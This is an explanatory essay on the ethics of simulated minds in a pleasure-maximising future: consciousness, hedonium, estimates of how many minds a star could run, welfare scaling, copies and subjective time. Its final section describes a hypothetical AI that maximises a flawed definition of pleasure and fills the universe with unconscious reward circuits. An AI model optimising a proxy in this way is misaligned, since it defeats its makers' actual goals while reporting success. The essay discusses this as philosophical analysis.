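# The welfare of simulated minds in a future built for pleasure

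## What simulated minds are and the roles they could have

A simulated mind, or digital mind, is a mind that runs on a computer. Some philosophers think a future civilisation could run enormous numbers of these minds and choose how they feel. A small literature in ethics and the philosophy of mind is about how the minds would fare.

In one version of that future, collectors around a star capture its light to power a vast bank of computers. Some of the minds on those computers repair the collectors, route power and improve the software. Others do no work, make no plans and hold no conversations. They only ever feel bliss, perhaps at an intensity no human brain can reach. Whoever owns or directs the system, perhaps a company, a government or a single AI system, decides how much power goes to repairs and how much to bliss.

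Engineers could make some of these minds by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. Such a copy, called an emulation, would remember that person's childhood. Other minds would have no human original. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and that some AIs built quite unlike a brain could be conscious too. The AI in charge, if there is one, would probably be a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

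In a future built for pleasure, the designers of simulated minds control valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. Toothache has negative valence and relief from it has positive valence. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that evolution set the human range to motivate reproduction rather than to make anyone happy. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom reduces most other pleasures. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could leave out these limits.

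### The assumption that computation can be conscious

All of this assumes that a computer running the right computation would be conscious in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system. If the assumption is false, the supposedly blissful minds in the scene are hardware that feels nothing and cannot be pleased or wronged.

This assumption is usually called computational functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. The computational version adds that the relevant activities are computations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) criticizes writers for often conflating the two, and says the computational version is probably the dominant view among computer scientists.

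*Sims and Vulnerability* presents a common argument that simulated minds could be conscious. It holds that brain cells obey physical laws, that equations can describe their behavior to any chosen precision, and that a computer can solve those equations. It concludes that a computer can simulate the activity of a brain, and that we have to take seriously the possibility that the simulation is conscious.

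The argument can fail in two places. First, it needs a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) can do whatever computing a brain does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that the original thesis concerned mathematical procedures, and its truth would not settle anything about brains. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adds that digital machines can generally only approximate continuous or chaotic processes. Second, even a perfect simulation might not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a lookup table that an observer has labelled as a mind. On its account, whether a simulation is conscious depends on whether the machine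 physically realises the causal organisation that consciousness requires, including how its parts would respond if someone intervened on them.

Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness is a property of living systems only, although he does not claim that a conscious artefact is impossible. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out if correct. Some would count only against computational functionalism and leave conscious digital machines possible. Others would make such machines unlikely in practice, and the strongest would make them impossible. Integrated information theory is in the strongest group on the reading its proponents favour. It ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware,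 so an ordinary processor would not become conscious by running a copy of a conscious brain.

Several of these objections apply specifically to ordinary digital chips. Campero and colleagues note that if consciousness needs analogue processing, strictly digital minds could not be conscious, but brain-like hardware might still support consciousness. A civilisation able to harness a star could presumably choose its hardware, so the scene might still be possible in altered form, using a different amount of energy.

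Surveys give a rough idea of how opinion divides. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience, and the median answer was 90%. They warn that their sample probably has too many people who already found the idea plausible or important. Philosophers in general are more doubtful. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions, and about 39% of those who answered on future AI systems accepted or leaned towards the view that some would be conscious. Forecasters invited to predict that figure in Pablo (2019), *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, had a combined guess of about 53%. The gap between 90% and 39% overstates the disagreement, because Caviola and Saad asked what is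 possible, while Bourget and Chalmers asked what future systems will be like.

Nothing here settles whether the right computation would be conscious. The arguments about simulated pleasure and simulated labour all concern what would follow if it were.

### Why the aim would be pleasure, and so much of it

A civilisation could run conscious simulations for many reasons. The case for filling computers with blissful minds combines two ethical views that are not specifically about computers.

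The first is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself for anyone and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses both words broadly, so that pleasure includes contentment, relief and tranquillity as well as ecstasy, and pain includes boredom and grief. It also distinguishes this ethical claim from the psychological claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Jeremy Bentham asserted both claims, but one can accept the ethical claim without the psychological one. For the hedonist, friendship and knowledge matter only for the pleasure they contain or bring about. Many philosophers reject this, often because they think a good life needs more than pleasant feeling.

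The second view is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Creating a happy mind adds to that total, just as benefiting an existing person does.

Put together, they turn ethics into something close to an engineering problem. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed amount of energy E, each mind costs c to run over its lifetime, and each has a lifetime balance of pleasure over pain of h. The energy supports E/c minds, and the total is

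V = (E / c) × h = E × (h / c).

Since E is fixed, only h/c, the pleasure per unit of energy, can improve. V does not depend on whether the minds resemble humans or include anyone alive today. If memory or conversation uses energy without adding enough pleasure to make up for it, a design without that feature has a higher V.

Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one. If all those months were equally pleasant, moving the energy from the human to the digital minds would produce 120 times as much pleasure. Making the digital minds happier than people would increase the total further.

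In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce writes that the classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter and energy, including humans and animals, into matter optimised for bliss. Self-copying probes would spread the process outwards at nearly the speed of light. Pearce adds that almost no one finds this prospect appealing.

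People who aren't utilitarians can also see some appeal in a future built for pleasure. In *Will Welfareans get to experience the future*, Michael Dickens bases most of the case on two premises, that the value of welfare adds up more or less linearly and that nothing is morally special about the human species. Someone who accepts firm moral rules against theft or killing could still hold both premises and want as much welfare as the rules allow.

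The linear premise looks like the weaker of the two. A commenter on Dickens's essay objected that running the same wonderful experience a billion times is surely not a billion times better than running it once. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of one program produce twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal, but a critic could accept that claim about quantity and still deny that the second run is worth as much as the first. Dickens disagreed with the commenter and also thought the point mattered little, because there might be enough different blissful experiences to fill the universe without repeats. If he is right about that, mass production could avoid the objection by varying the experiences.

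### Hedonium, dolorium and utilitronium

Carl Shulman introduced the term "hedonium" for the blissful part of the scene in a March 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012). He started from "computronium", matter that forms the most capable computing hardware a mature technology could build. Hedonium is computronium designed to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" is computronium designed to yield the most pain. Shulman wanted to compare the two, and his default guess was that they would be equally efficient.

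The definitions matter for the arithmetic above because hedonium is whatever maximises h/c. Shulman argued that, for hedonistic utilitarians, if a civilisation that spread across the galaxy spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, the welfare of humans, animals and computers optimised for other tasks would be a negligible part of the total. Counted that way, the repair minds in the scene would add very little, however many there are.

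The term "utilitronium" is older and broader. The wiki of the forum LessWrong has an entry for it, whose editors include Ruby, Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity (2010). PeerInfinity created the page on 7 June 2010 and noted that the idea was already circulating in comments on the site. Utilitronium means matter optimised for utility, so what it consists of depends on the goal. In PeerInfinity's examples, utilitronium for a machine whose only goal is paperclips is paperclips, while for a classical utilitarian it is probably computronium running minds in the highest possible pleasure. A later version of the page adds that for more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best. There may therefore be no utilitronium for a person who values variety, or a history with some struggle in it.

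Writers often treat "hedonium" and "utilitronium" as synonyms. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, which credits the term to Shulman, mentions this usage and a wider sense of "utilitronium", in which a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences would want utilitronium made of those. The entry defines hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources optimised for pleasurable experience, but leaves out Shulman's ratio of pleasure to energy.

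Dickens dislikes the word "hedonium" because it sounds like a thing, when it is supposed to refer to sentient beings of great value. He prefers "Welfareans". His complaint has some merit, because "How much hedonium should we make?" sounds like a question about fuel rather than about how many people like this we should create, and why.

### Three roles

The scene contains three kinds of party. A worker mind is a simulated mind that someone creates to do work, like the minds that repair the collectors. A pleasure mind is a simulated mind that someone creates so that it will feel pleasure. An exploiter system is a person, organisation or AI that takes unfair advantage of other minds' labour or experiences.

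The distinction between workers and exploiters is provisional, though related ideas appear in the literature. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* warns that focusing on highly capable "AI workers" can miss the many other kinds of mind a very large future would hold, some of them at the mercy of whoever owns the computer they run on. Bostrom and Shulman worry about an "exploited underclass" of digital minds. But the literature has no settled definition of an exploiter in this setting, and the hard part is defining "unfair".

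The first two labels describe why someone made a mind, not how well its life goes. A worker mind might love its work, and a badly designed pleasure mind might not enjoy itself much. The third label describes conduct, so whoever directs the computers in the scene is not an exploiter just by being in charge.

One mind can also fill two roles. In Pearce's preferred future, minds run on "gradients of intelligent bliss". They always feel wonderful, but some moments feel better than others, and the differences give them the information they need to act sensibly. Pearce thinks such minds could look after the universe, which they couldn't do in uniform bliss. They would be both worker minds and pleasure minds if their makers wanted both the maintenance and the bliss.

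A simulated mind can also be both a worker and an exploiter. Bostrom and Shulman describe an unusually compliant individual that copies itself in huge numbers because compliant workers are in demand. If the original keeps what its copies earn while working alongside them, it could be exploiting minds that began as exact duplicates of itself. They also raise the possibility that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". An AI that did this while working for a firm would be both a worker and an exploiter.

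An exploiter of digital minds need not be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman name profit-oriented firms and states among the likely creators of digital minds, and neither has to feel anything to treat its workers badly. A superintelligence with goals but no experiences could also exploit them. A human owner who exploits a worker at least enjoys the proceeds, but on a hedonist view an unconscious owner has no well-being to increase, however many resources it controls.

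The reason a mind exists can differ from the benefit it gets from existing, for pleasure minds as much as for workers. Someone who builds a pleasure mind to raise the universal total wants its pleasure, but may care about the mind itself only as the place where the pleasure happens. Shulman mentions agents who might "fork off" hedonium out of their own love of pleasure, and it is not obvious whether such an agent would be benefiting itself, somebody new, or neither. Bostrom and Shulman say that a being has moral status when it or its interests matter for its own sake. By that standard, we need to know for whose sake each of these minds exists and whether its existence serves its own interests, as well as how much work or pleasure the computers produce.

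## How energy and computers could be turned into pleasure

The amount of pleasure a star could produce depends on how many minds its energy could run and how much pleasure each mind would have. A well-known estimate covers the number of minds, although one of its inputs is close to a guess. Researchers have made arguments about the pleasure per mind but have not put numbers on it.

### How many minds a star could run

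The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper from 2003. He imagined a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, that performs 10^42 operations per second. He put the processing power of a human brain at about 10^17 operations per second or less, and thought that simulating some surroundings for the mind to live in would not add much. The number of human-like minds that could run at once around one star is then

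10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25.

The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars by Bostrom's count, so computers powered by them could run 10^38 minds. Bostrom also calculated that if ten billion biological humans lived around each star instead, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. Moving from bodies to computers therefore multiplies the population by 10^15, or a million billion.

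The figure of 10^42 operations per second is the star's power output multiplied by the computers' efficiency. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so the computers would have to perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per joule. Each mind would then use about 40 watts, roughly twice what a human brain uses. The Sun's output is well established, but most stars are dimmer, which could lower the supercluster total by a factor of ten or so. Known physics allows the required efficiency, but today's computers fall far short of it.

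The weakest assumption is the 10^17 operations per mind. That figure is an estimate of how much processing a brain does, and nobody knows how much of that a mind needs to feel anything. If a thousandth of it were enough, one star could run 10^28 minds. If a simulation had to follow the brain's chemistry so closely that it took a million times more operations, the star could run only 10^19. The high estimate depends partly on whether a reward circuit alone would count as a mind.

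Forecasts for the next few decades are far smaller. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050. The mean is higher, at 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of simulated people or digital office workers. Shiller guesses how many customers would want each possible product, such as virtual friends and game characters. He expects computing power to be sufficient for most purposes, so demand limits the number.

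Bostrom's figure is therefore an estimate of capacity, while Shiller's is a sales forecast. The type on Shiller's list closest to a pleasure mind is the "simulant", which lives its own life in a virtual world while people watch it for fun, study it or leave it alone. The two estimates also count different things. Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it is conscious. All 1.34 billion of his digital minds might therefore feel nothing, and a mind that only feels bliss would have few of these traits.

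Counting individuals can also be misleading. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week and that a simulant runs continuously, so one simulant is active for as many hours as 28 virtual friends.

Shiller's report also estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of chips, and the result again depends on how much computation a mind needs. One worked example assumes that the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second in 2050 and that 0.1% of this capacity goes to digital minds. If each mind needs 10^18 operations per second, this share could run 20,000 minds. Another of Shiller's projections for 2050 uses the same 0.1% share but bases the computation per mind on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and gives 284 billion minds. A more optimistic forecast of chip production explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from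 the different assumptions about computation per mind.

### Minds that get more out of each unit of energy

The total amount of well-being depends on both the number of minds and how efficiently each one turns resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They prefer this to the older term "utility monster", which they find insulting. That term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined creatures that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. How super-beneficiaries might come to exist is a separate question from what they could fairly claim from everyone else.

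The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of lives. Copying is a fast way to produce them. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby, whereas a computer can copy a complete adult mind as fast as any other large file. Engineers therefore have to find a very efficient design only once and can then run it on whatever hardware is available, although copying doesn't make any one mind more efficient.

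Another way to produce more pleasure is to run digital minds faster. Computer chips run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Such a mind could live through thousands of years in one calendar year. But they cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that, up to speeds well beyond human ones, doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, and they expect the hardware needed to rise more steeply near the limits of technology.

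Running one mind at a thousand times human speed takes about as many resources as running a thousand minds at human speed, and both produce the same amount of experienced time. A civilisation with fixed resources therefore can't increase the total through speed alone. Speed matters more on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, because the extra years go to a mind that already exists.

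Minds could also spend more of their time in pleasant states, which Shulman and Bostrom call hedonic skew. This requires only pleasures that humans have already felt. Suppose we score experience from −10 to +10 and a fairly happy person averages +1 over a lifetime. A mind that stayed at +5, which most people have reached at times, would get five times as much pleasure out of each hour. Humans could move in this direction too, perhaps with drugs or brain surgery, but that might be expensive. A large enough change might also leave someone who is no longer the same person, a problem that doesn't arise for a mind designed this way from the start.

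The most speculative path is to create pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. If stronger feelings produce stronger efforts, evolution should tune each feeling to the effort that best serves reproduction. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds may lose every chance to reproduce. No benefit is that urgent, since starvation takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Evolution therefore had more reason to produce extreme pain than extreme pleasure. By this argument, an engineer could make a pleasure as strong as the worst human pain, and might be able to make a stronger one.

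The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has a different explanation for why pleasure is scarce. *Sentience and brain size* summarises his suggestion that feelings use energy, so evolution gives animals only as much feeling as it takes to get them to act, though the page describes the biology as uncertain. If Ng is right, intense pleasure might also take more energy in a digital mind. A mind that felt ten times the pleasure but used ten times the power would be no more efficient.

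The evolutionary argument is a good reason to doubt that the best human experiences are the best possible ones, but it doesn't show how much better experiences could be. It also assumes that more intense feelings motivate more strongly, which may not hold for a mind that has nothing to do.

There might also be a limit to how intense pleasure can get, since it is hard to see how a pleasure that already fills a mind's whole attention could get any stronger. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense pleasure. Whether building larger minds is a good use of energy depends on how much energy they need.

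### Large minds or small ones

Suppose a mind that costs c to run has welfare c^a. The exponent a sets how quickly welfare grows as minds get more expensive. A budget B pays for B/c minds, so the total is

(B / c) × c^a = B × c^(a−1).

Take a budget of 1,000,000. It could run a million minds that cost 1 each, or a hundred minds that cost 10,000 each.

| Exponent a | Total welfare of a million small minds | Total welfare of a hundred large minds |
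|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

A large mind that uses 10,000 times the resources of a small one has 100 times its welfare when a is 0.5 and a million times its welfare when a is 1.5.

The formula doesn't favour minds of human size. If a is below 1, the best choice is the kind of mind that needs the fewest resources to feel anything. If a is above 1, the best choice is a single mind that uses all the available resources. If a is exactly 1, size makes no difference.

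A medium-sized mind can produce the most welfare per unit of resources only if welfare grows faster than resource use up to some size and more slowly after that. This could happen if every mind needs some basic machinery before it can feel anything. Suppose the machinery uses f units of resources, the whole mind uses c, and welfare is (c − f)^a, with a below 1. Welfare per unit of resources is then highest when c = f / (1 − a). If a is 0.5, the best mind uses twice as many resources as the basic machinery, and if a is 0.9 it uses ten times as many. For human-sized minds to be best, f / (1 − a) would have to match the resources a human-sized mind uses. That would be a coincidence, since our brains did not evolve to maximize happiness per unit of resources.

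It isn't clear how large f is. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be slightly conscious, but they think a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. If so, very small minds would be an inefficient way to produce pleasure even if a is low.

Most of the evidence about the exponent *a* comes from arguments over how much animals matter. *On moral scaling laws* describes possible relationships between a mind's complexity and its moral worth, ranging from no effect to exponential growth. Its opening example is the shrimp, whose brain has roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as ours. Suppose the number of neurons stands in for the resources a mind needs. If a shrimp suffers 10% as much as a human would in a comparable state, *a* is 0.2. If it suffers a hundred-thousandth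 as much, *a* is 1. A value of 0.2 would favour a vast number of tiny minds, while a value of 1 would make size irrelevant.

*Is brain size morally relevant* rejects both weighting brains purely by size and counting every brain equally. A compromise would set a between 0 and 1, which favours small minds. But one reason the paper gives for this extra weight is that small animals are better optimised for efficiency, and an engineer could optimise a large mind as well. The paper also suggests that parts of a large brain might be isolated enough to resemble small individuals. The choice between one large mind and many small ones would then be less sharp than the formula implies.

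There is also a case for a higher exponent. *Experience size* compares an experience to a population. A larger population can have more welfare even if everyone in it feels the same as everyone in a smaller one, and one experience might similarly be bigger than another without being more intense. If the size of an experience grows in proportion to the computation behind it, the exponent *a* would be about 1.

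Carl Shulman makes a related argument in a comment on *Why might one value animals far less than humans*. If a billion people gradually joined their minds into one network, it would be strange if they ended up with only as much experience as one to ten people. Shulman guesses that the joined mind would have at least roughly as much experience as the separate minds had. This counts against a very low value for the exponent a, at least for minds made by joining. It does not show that a is above 1, because a joined mind with the experience of a billion people would also need about as many resources to run as a billion people.

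When we are uncertain about a, whether large or small minds look better on average depends on which size of mind we assume has a known value. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If we know what a small mind is worth, the small minds in the table total 1,000,000 either way, while the large minds average about 50,000,000, so large minds look about fifty times better. If we instead assume that a large mind is worth 1 whatever a is, the hundred large minds total 100. The million small minds are then worth 10,000 if a is 0.5 and 1 if a is 1.5, an average of about 5,000, so small minds look about fifty times better. We know most about minds of our own size, which are neither the small nor the large minds in the table, so the average does not settle which to build.

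### Whether identical copies add up

The easiest way to fill a star's computers would be to find the best design and run it 10^25 times. This would produce more pleasure only if each run adds a new experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. He calls the view that there are two experiences "Duplication" and the view that there is one experience with two physical bases "Unification". This question is separate from whether there are two people.

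He defends Duplication mainly by pointing to what follows if it is false. Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in terrible pain. On Unification the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason not to make it. Unification has a worse result if the universe is infinite, as he thought likely. Every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly occur somewhere, so nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Our own brains would also behave very strangely. Yours might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later when it entered a more common one.

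Bostrom also argues that if identical experiences count only once, our measurements are much weaker evidence about the world. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, some observers get a faulty reading of 3.1. We can still trust our measurement if most observers see the correct value. But if identical experiences count only once, the number of observers who see each value makes no difference.

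The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until each brain is made entirely of the other's matter. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side of the table, though there was no moment at which you crossed it. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two separate streams of experience throughout the operation, whatever we decide about which person is where. That seems right, because the thought experiment is about where a person is and doesn't settle how many experiences there are.

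Bostrom's own arguments are not conclusive either. Most of them show that Unification would make ethics and science much harder, but it could still be true. An infinite universe is also a problem for anyone who adds up pleasure, even if Duplication is true, because adding to an infinite total does not make it larger. Duplication still lets us say that a new copy in pain means more pain here, whereas someone who accepts Unification needs another explanation of why making the copy would be wrong.

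Suppose pleasure is mass-produced through 10^25 identical runs, and a single run contains h units of pleasure. The total is 10^25 × h units on Duplication but only h on Unification, so on Unification nearly all of the star's energy would be wasted.

The objection to Dickens's essay points to a middle position, in which repeats are real experiences but worth less. Suppose each extra copy is worth 1% less than the one before. Then the total value can never exceed 100 times the value of the first copy, however many copies there are.

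Varying the experiences, as Dickens's reply suggests, would take few changes to the design. A design with 84 two-option features, each affecting how the mind felt, would have 2^84 combinations, or about 2 × 10^25, enough for every mind around the star to be unique. Making every mind in the whole supercluster unique would take 127 features. The differences would have to be in the experience and not only in the code, and someone who discounts repeats might also discount near-repeats. On Unification, variety would not help in an infinite universe, because every variation would already exist somewhere else.

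Even if Duplication is true, it is not always obvious how many copies there are. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire running a conscious program. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, splitting the computer into two that do the same thing side by side. He argues that a second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs. Inserting the insulation need not increase the machine's energy use. If he is right, thick wires waste potential pleasure, and an engineer should split every circuit until the pieces are barely large enough to work.

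But barely working circuits make mistakes. Bostrom also considers a computer whose parts give the right output only with some probability, but which by luck runs the whole program correctly. It seems arbitrary to pick an exact level of reliability at which experience suddenly appears, so he suggests that there could be a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. The mind would not notice anything missing, just as you would not notice if an identical copy of you stopped running. An unreliable computer might therefore contain less pleasure than it seems to, and we could not find out by asking the minds inside.

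### Whether a faster mind gets more

The comparison between one fast mind and a thousand slower ones assumed that pleasure should be measured in subjective time. Bostrom and Shulman make the same assumption, holding that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen argues against this assumption in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He mostly discusses pain but expects the same conclusions to apply to pleasure.

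Mogensen starts by separating how long an experience feels from how long someone believes it lasted. If you have six minutes of pain and wrongly believe it was five, you are no better off. So if subjective time matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself. He looks at two accounts of what that could be.

On one account, time seems to slow down in a car crash because the driver's thoughts speed up, which makes outside events seem slow in comparison. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling well, but doubts that faster thinking in itself makes a pain worse. If a headache lasts a minute and hurts equally throughout, it is hard to see why the speed of your other thoughts should matter. Faster thinking might make the headache hurt more, but that would be a change in its intensity.

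The other account holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more frames per second. There is some evidence for frames in human vision, and some animals can see much faster changes than we can. A light that flickers more than about 60 times a second looks steady to a human, while for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, the limit is 146. If each frame of pain were one unit of suffering, a mind with more frames would suffer more. But Mogensen points out that experience could also be continuous. There would then be no frames to count, but pain could still be worse if it lasted longer.

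Frames could also matter if there are gaps between them. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and is followed by y milliseconds without experience, packing the frames more tightly removes the gaps, so more of each minute contains pain. Removing the gaps completely makes the pain worse by a factor of 1 + y/x, which is the upper limit, and equals 2 if frames and gaps are equally long. For a million-fold speed-up to produce a million times as much pain, conscious moments would have to fill only about a millionth of ordinary waking life. This explanation also doesn't depend on subjective time, since the pain gets worse by filling more clock time.

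The strongest support for subjective time comes from a thought experiment about simulations, which Mogensen takes seriously. Tiny probes record all activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her life, sometimes over decades and sometimes in less than an hour. Every run performs the same computations and seems exactly the same from the inside. This suggests that the computer's speed makes no difference to how good Simone's life feels.

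Mogensen replies that whether the two lives seem "exactly the same" depends on which moments we compare. Ten minutes after each one starts, they are completely different, because the fast Simone is already middle-aged. They match only if we line them up by subjective time, which assumes the answer. He admits that lining them up by clock time assumes the opposite answer.

He also rejects the rule that two experiences are equally good or bad if there is any way of lining them up so that they match. If two minds with almost no memory feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two, we can match every moment of the first experience to a moment of the second, but two seconds of pain are surely worse. The example counts against this rule, but it does not show that clock time determines how bad the pain is, since the second mind also lives through twice as many moments.

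He also considers the argument that a mind is a computation and that abstract computations have no particular duration. He answers that this is a known limitation of abstract models of computation, not a discovery about minds. Any real experience takes place in time, and a full account of it must include its duration.

Mogensen presents this as a challenge, not a proof. He knows of no account of subjective time on which it clearly matters, but he accepts that someone might find one.

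If we measure pleasure by clock time instead of subjective time, the best use of a computer is to slow every mind down and run as many as possible. Suppose a budget can run a thousand minds at human speed for a year. It could also run one mind at a thousand times that speed, or a million minds at a thousandth of it. All three options contain a thousand years of subjective experience. In clock time, the single fast mind has one year of pleasure, the thousand minds have a thousand years between them, and the million slow minds have a million.

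Many people will find this absurd, because a mind run at a thousandth of human speed would live through less than nine hours of its own life in a year. It is hard to believe that those hours contain as much pleasure as a year of the same bliss at normal speed. A defender of clock time could answer that a slow computer performs brief steps with long pauses between them. If the mind feels something only during the steps, slowing it down adds no pleasure. But if the experience continues through the pauses, the argument for slow minds holds, and the practical limit would be memory, because each mind needs its own storage however slowly it runs.

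## Whether pleasure without a full mind is good for anyone

Bostrom's estimate of how many minds a star could run assumed minds about as complex as a human brain. A designer who cares only about pleasure has a reason to build something simpler. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI that has hedonism as its final goal and aims to fill the universe with hedonium. To save computing power, it leaves out every faculty that pleasure doesn't need. It might simulate only a brain's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, planning or language. It might model that circuitry coarsely, without simulating individual neurons. It could also replace common computations with a lookup table (a stored list of answers) and let many minds share most of their machinery.

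In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that computers across the observable universe could emulate at least 10^58 human lives. He assumes that the emulated people are happy and spend their time with one another in virtual worlds. Many people who like that future would be dismayed by a universe of reward circuits, but an AI whose only goal is to maximize pleasure would choose the circuits if they produced pleasure more efficiently.

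### Taking a mind apart

Suppose we start with an emulation of a pianist who is listening to music and is as happy as anyone has ever been, and then remove one faculty at a time.

A simulated woman who has lost her language can't say that she is happy or think it in words. Babies and dogs have no language either, and few people doubt that they enjoy things. She is still someone, and her life can still go well in roughly the way a dog's can. So far the loss is mainly ours, because we can no longer ask her how she feels.

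Next we remove planning and self-control, which psychologists call executive function. She can't decide to learn the piece tomorrow. Most dreams are like this, and some dreams are delightful, so the experience probably survives. But she no longer has any projects, and much of what people mean by a life going well depends on them.

Removing long-term memory takes away her past. People with severe amnesia still laugh at jokes and enjoy their food, which suggests that the pleasure would survive this too. Plato still thought the loss was serious. In the *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or reason. He would not remember having enjoyed himself, or even realise that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a sea creature, not a human, and Protarchus has no reply.

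Without short-term memory, a listener couldn't hear a melody, because she couldn't hold on to the last few notes. She would have only one instant of sound after another. It isn't clear that an experience can be that brief. If it can, there may still be a subject at each instant, but not one who lasts to the next.

Then we take away perception, including anything she might imagine, and her bliss is no longer about anything. Good moods come close to this, since people sometimes wake up happy for no reason. Whether pleasure could survive on its own depends on what pleasure is. Bramble (2016) argues that hedonists should adopt a felt-quality theory, on which an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. Bramble rejects attitude-based theories, on which an experience is pleasant because the person having it takes some attitude towards it, such as wanting it. If the felt-quality theory is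 right, pleasure might be possible on its own. If pleasure requires wanting the experience, the AI has to keep whatever parts of a mind are needed for wanting.

Only the pianist's reward circuitry is left, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether that is enough for conscious pleasure. According to global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, speech and planning. We have removed those systems, so none are left to receive the pleasure. Removing them all could end the experience, even though each removal seemed harmless while the remaining faculties could still support it. Other theories locate consciousness in feedback within a much smaller circuit, and if they are right, the pianist might still feel wonderful.

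Using a lookup table to reduce computation skips the processing that would normally produce an answer, so if consciousness depends on a system's internal causes, some of the experience may disappear too. Sharing parts between circuits also reduces computation, but when a million circuits share nearly all their parts, it is unclear whether there are a million pleasures or one. This is a harder version of the puzzle about identical copies.

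### When the AI's definition of pleasure is wrong

Bostrom's AI checks each shortcut against its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is slightly too broad, the result could be far worse than a small loss of pleasure, because the AI looks for whatever meets the definition using the fewest resources.

Suppose two designs satisfy the AI's definition of pleasure, but one uses 1,000 units of energy and really feels bliss, while the other uses 1 unit and feels nothing. The AI will build only the second design and record a thousand times as much pleasure as the first would have produced with the same energy, although the true amount is zero. The result is the same even if the definition is right about almost every system humans have ever met, because the AI will look for the exceptions.

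An AI that was unsure which systems are conscious could still choose bare reward circuits over full minds. Suppose it gives a full mind a 90% chance of being conscious and a circuit a 5% chance, but can run a hundred circuits with the resources one mind needs. The circuits' expected pleasure is 100 × 0.05 = 5, compared with 0.9 for the full mind. The AI would choose the circuits despite a 95% chance that none of them felt anything. It would choose the full mind only if the chance for a circuit fell below 0.9%. Someone who didn't want to risk a universe where nothing is conscious could spread the resources over several designs, but this would lower the expected total.

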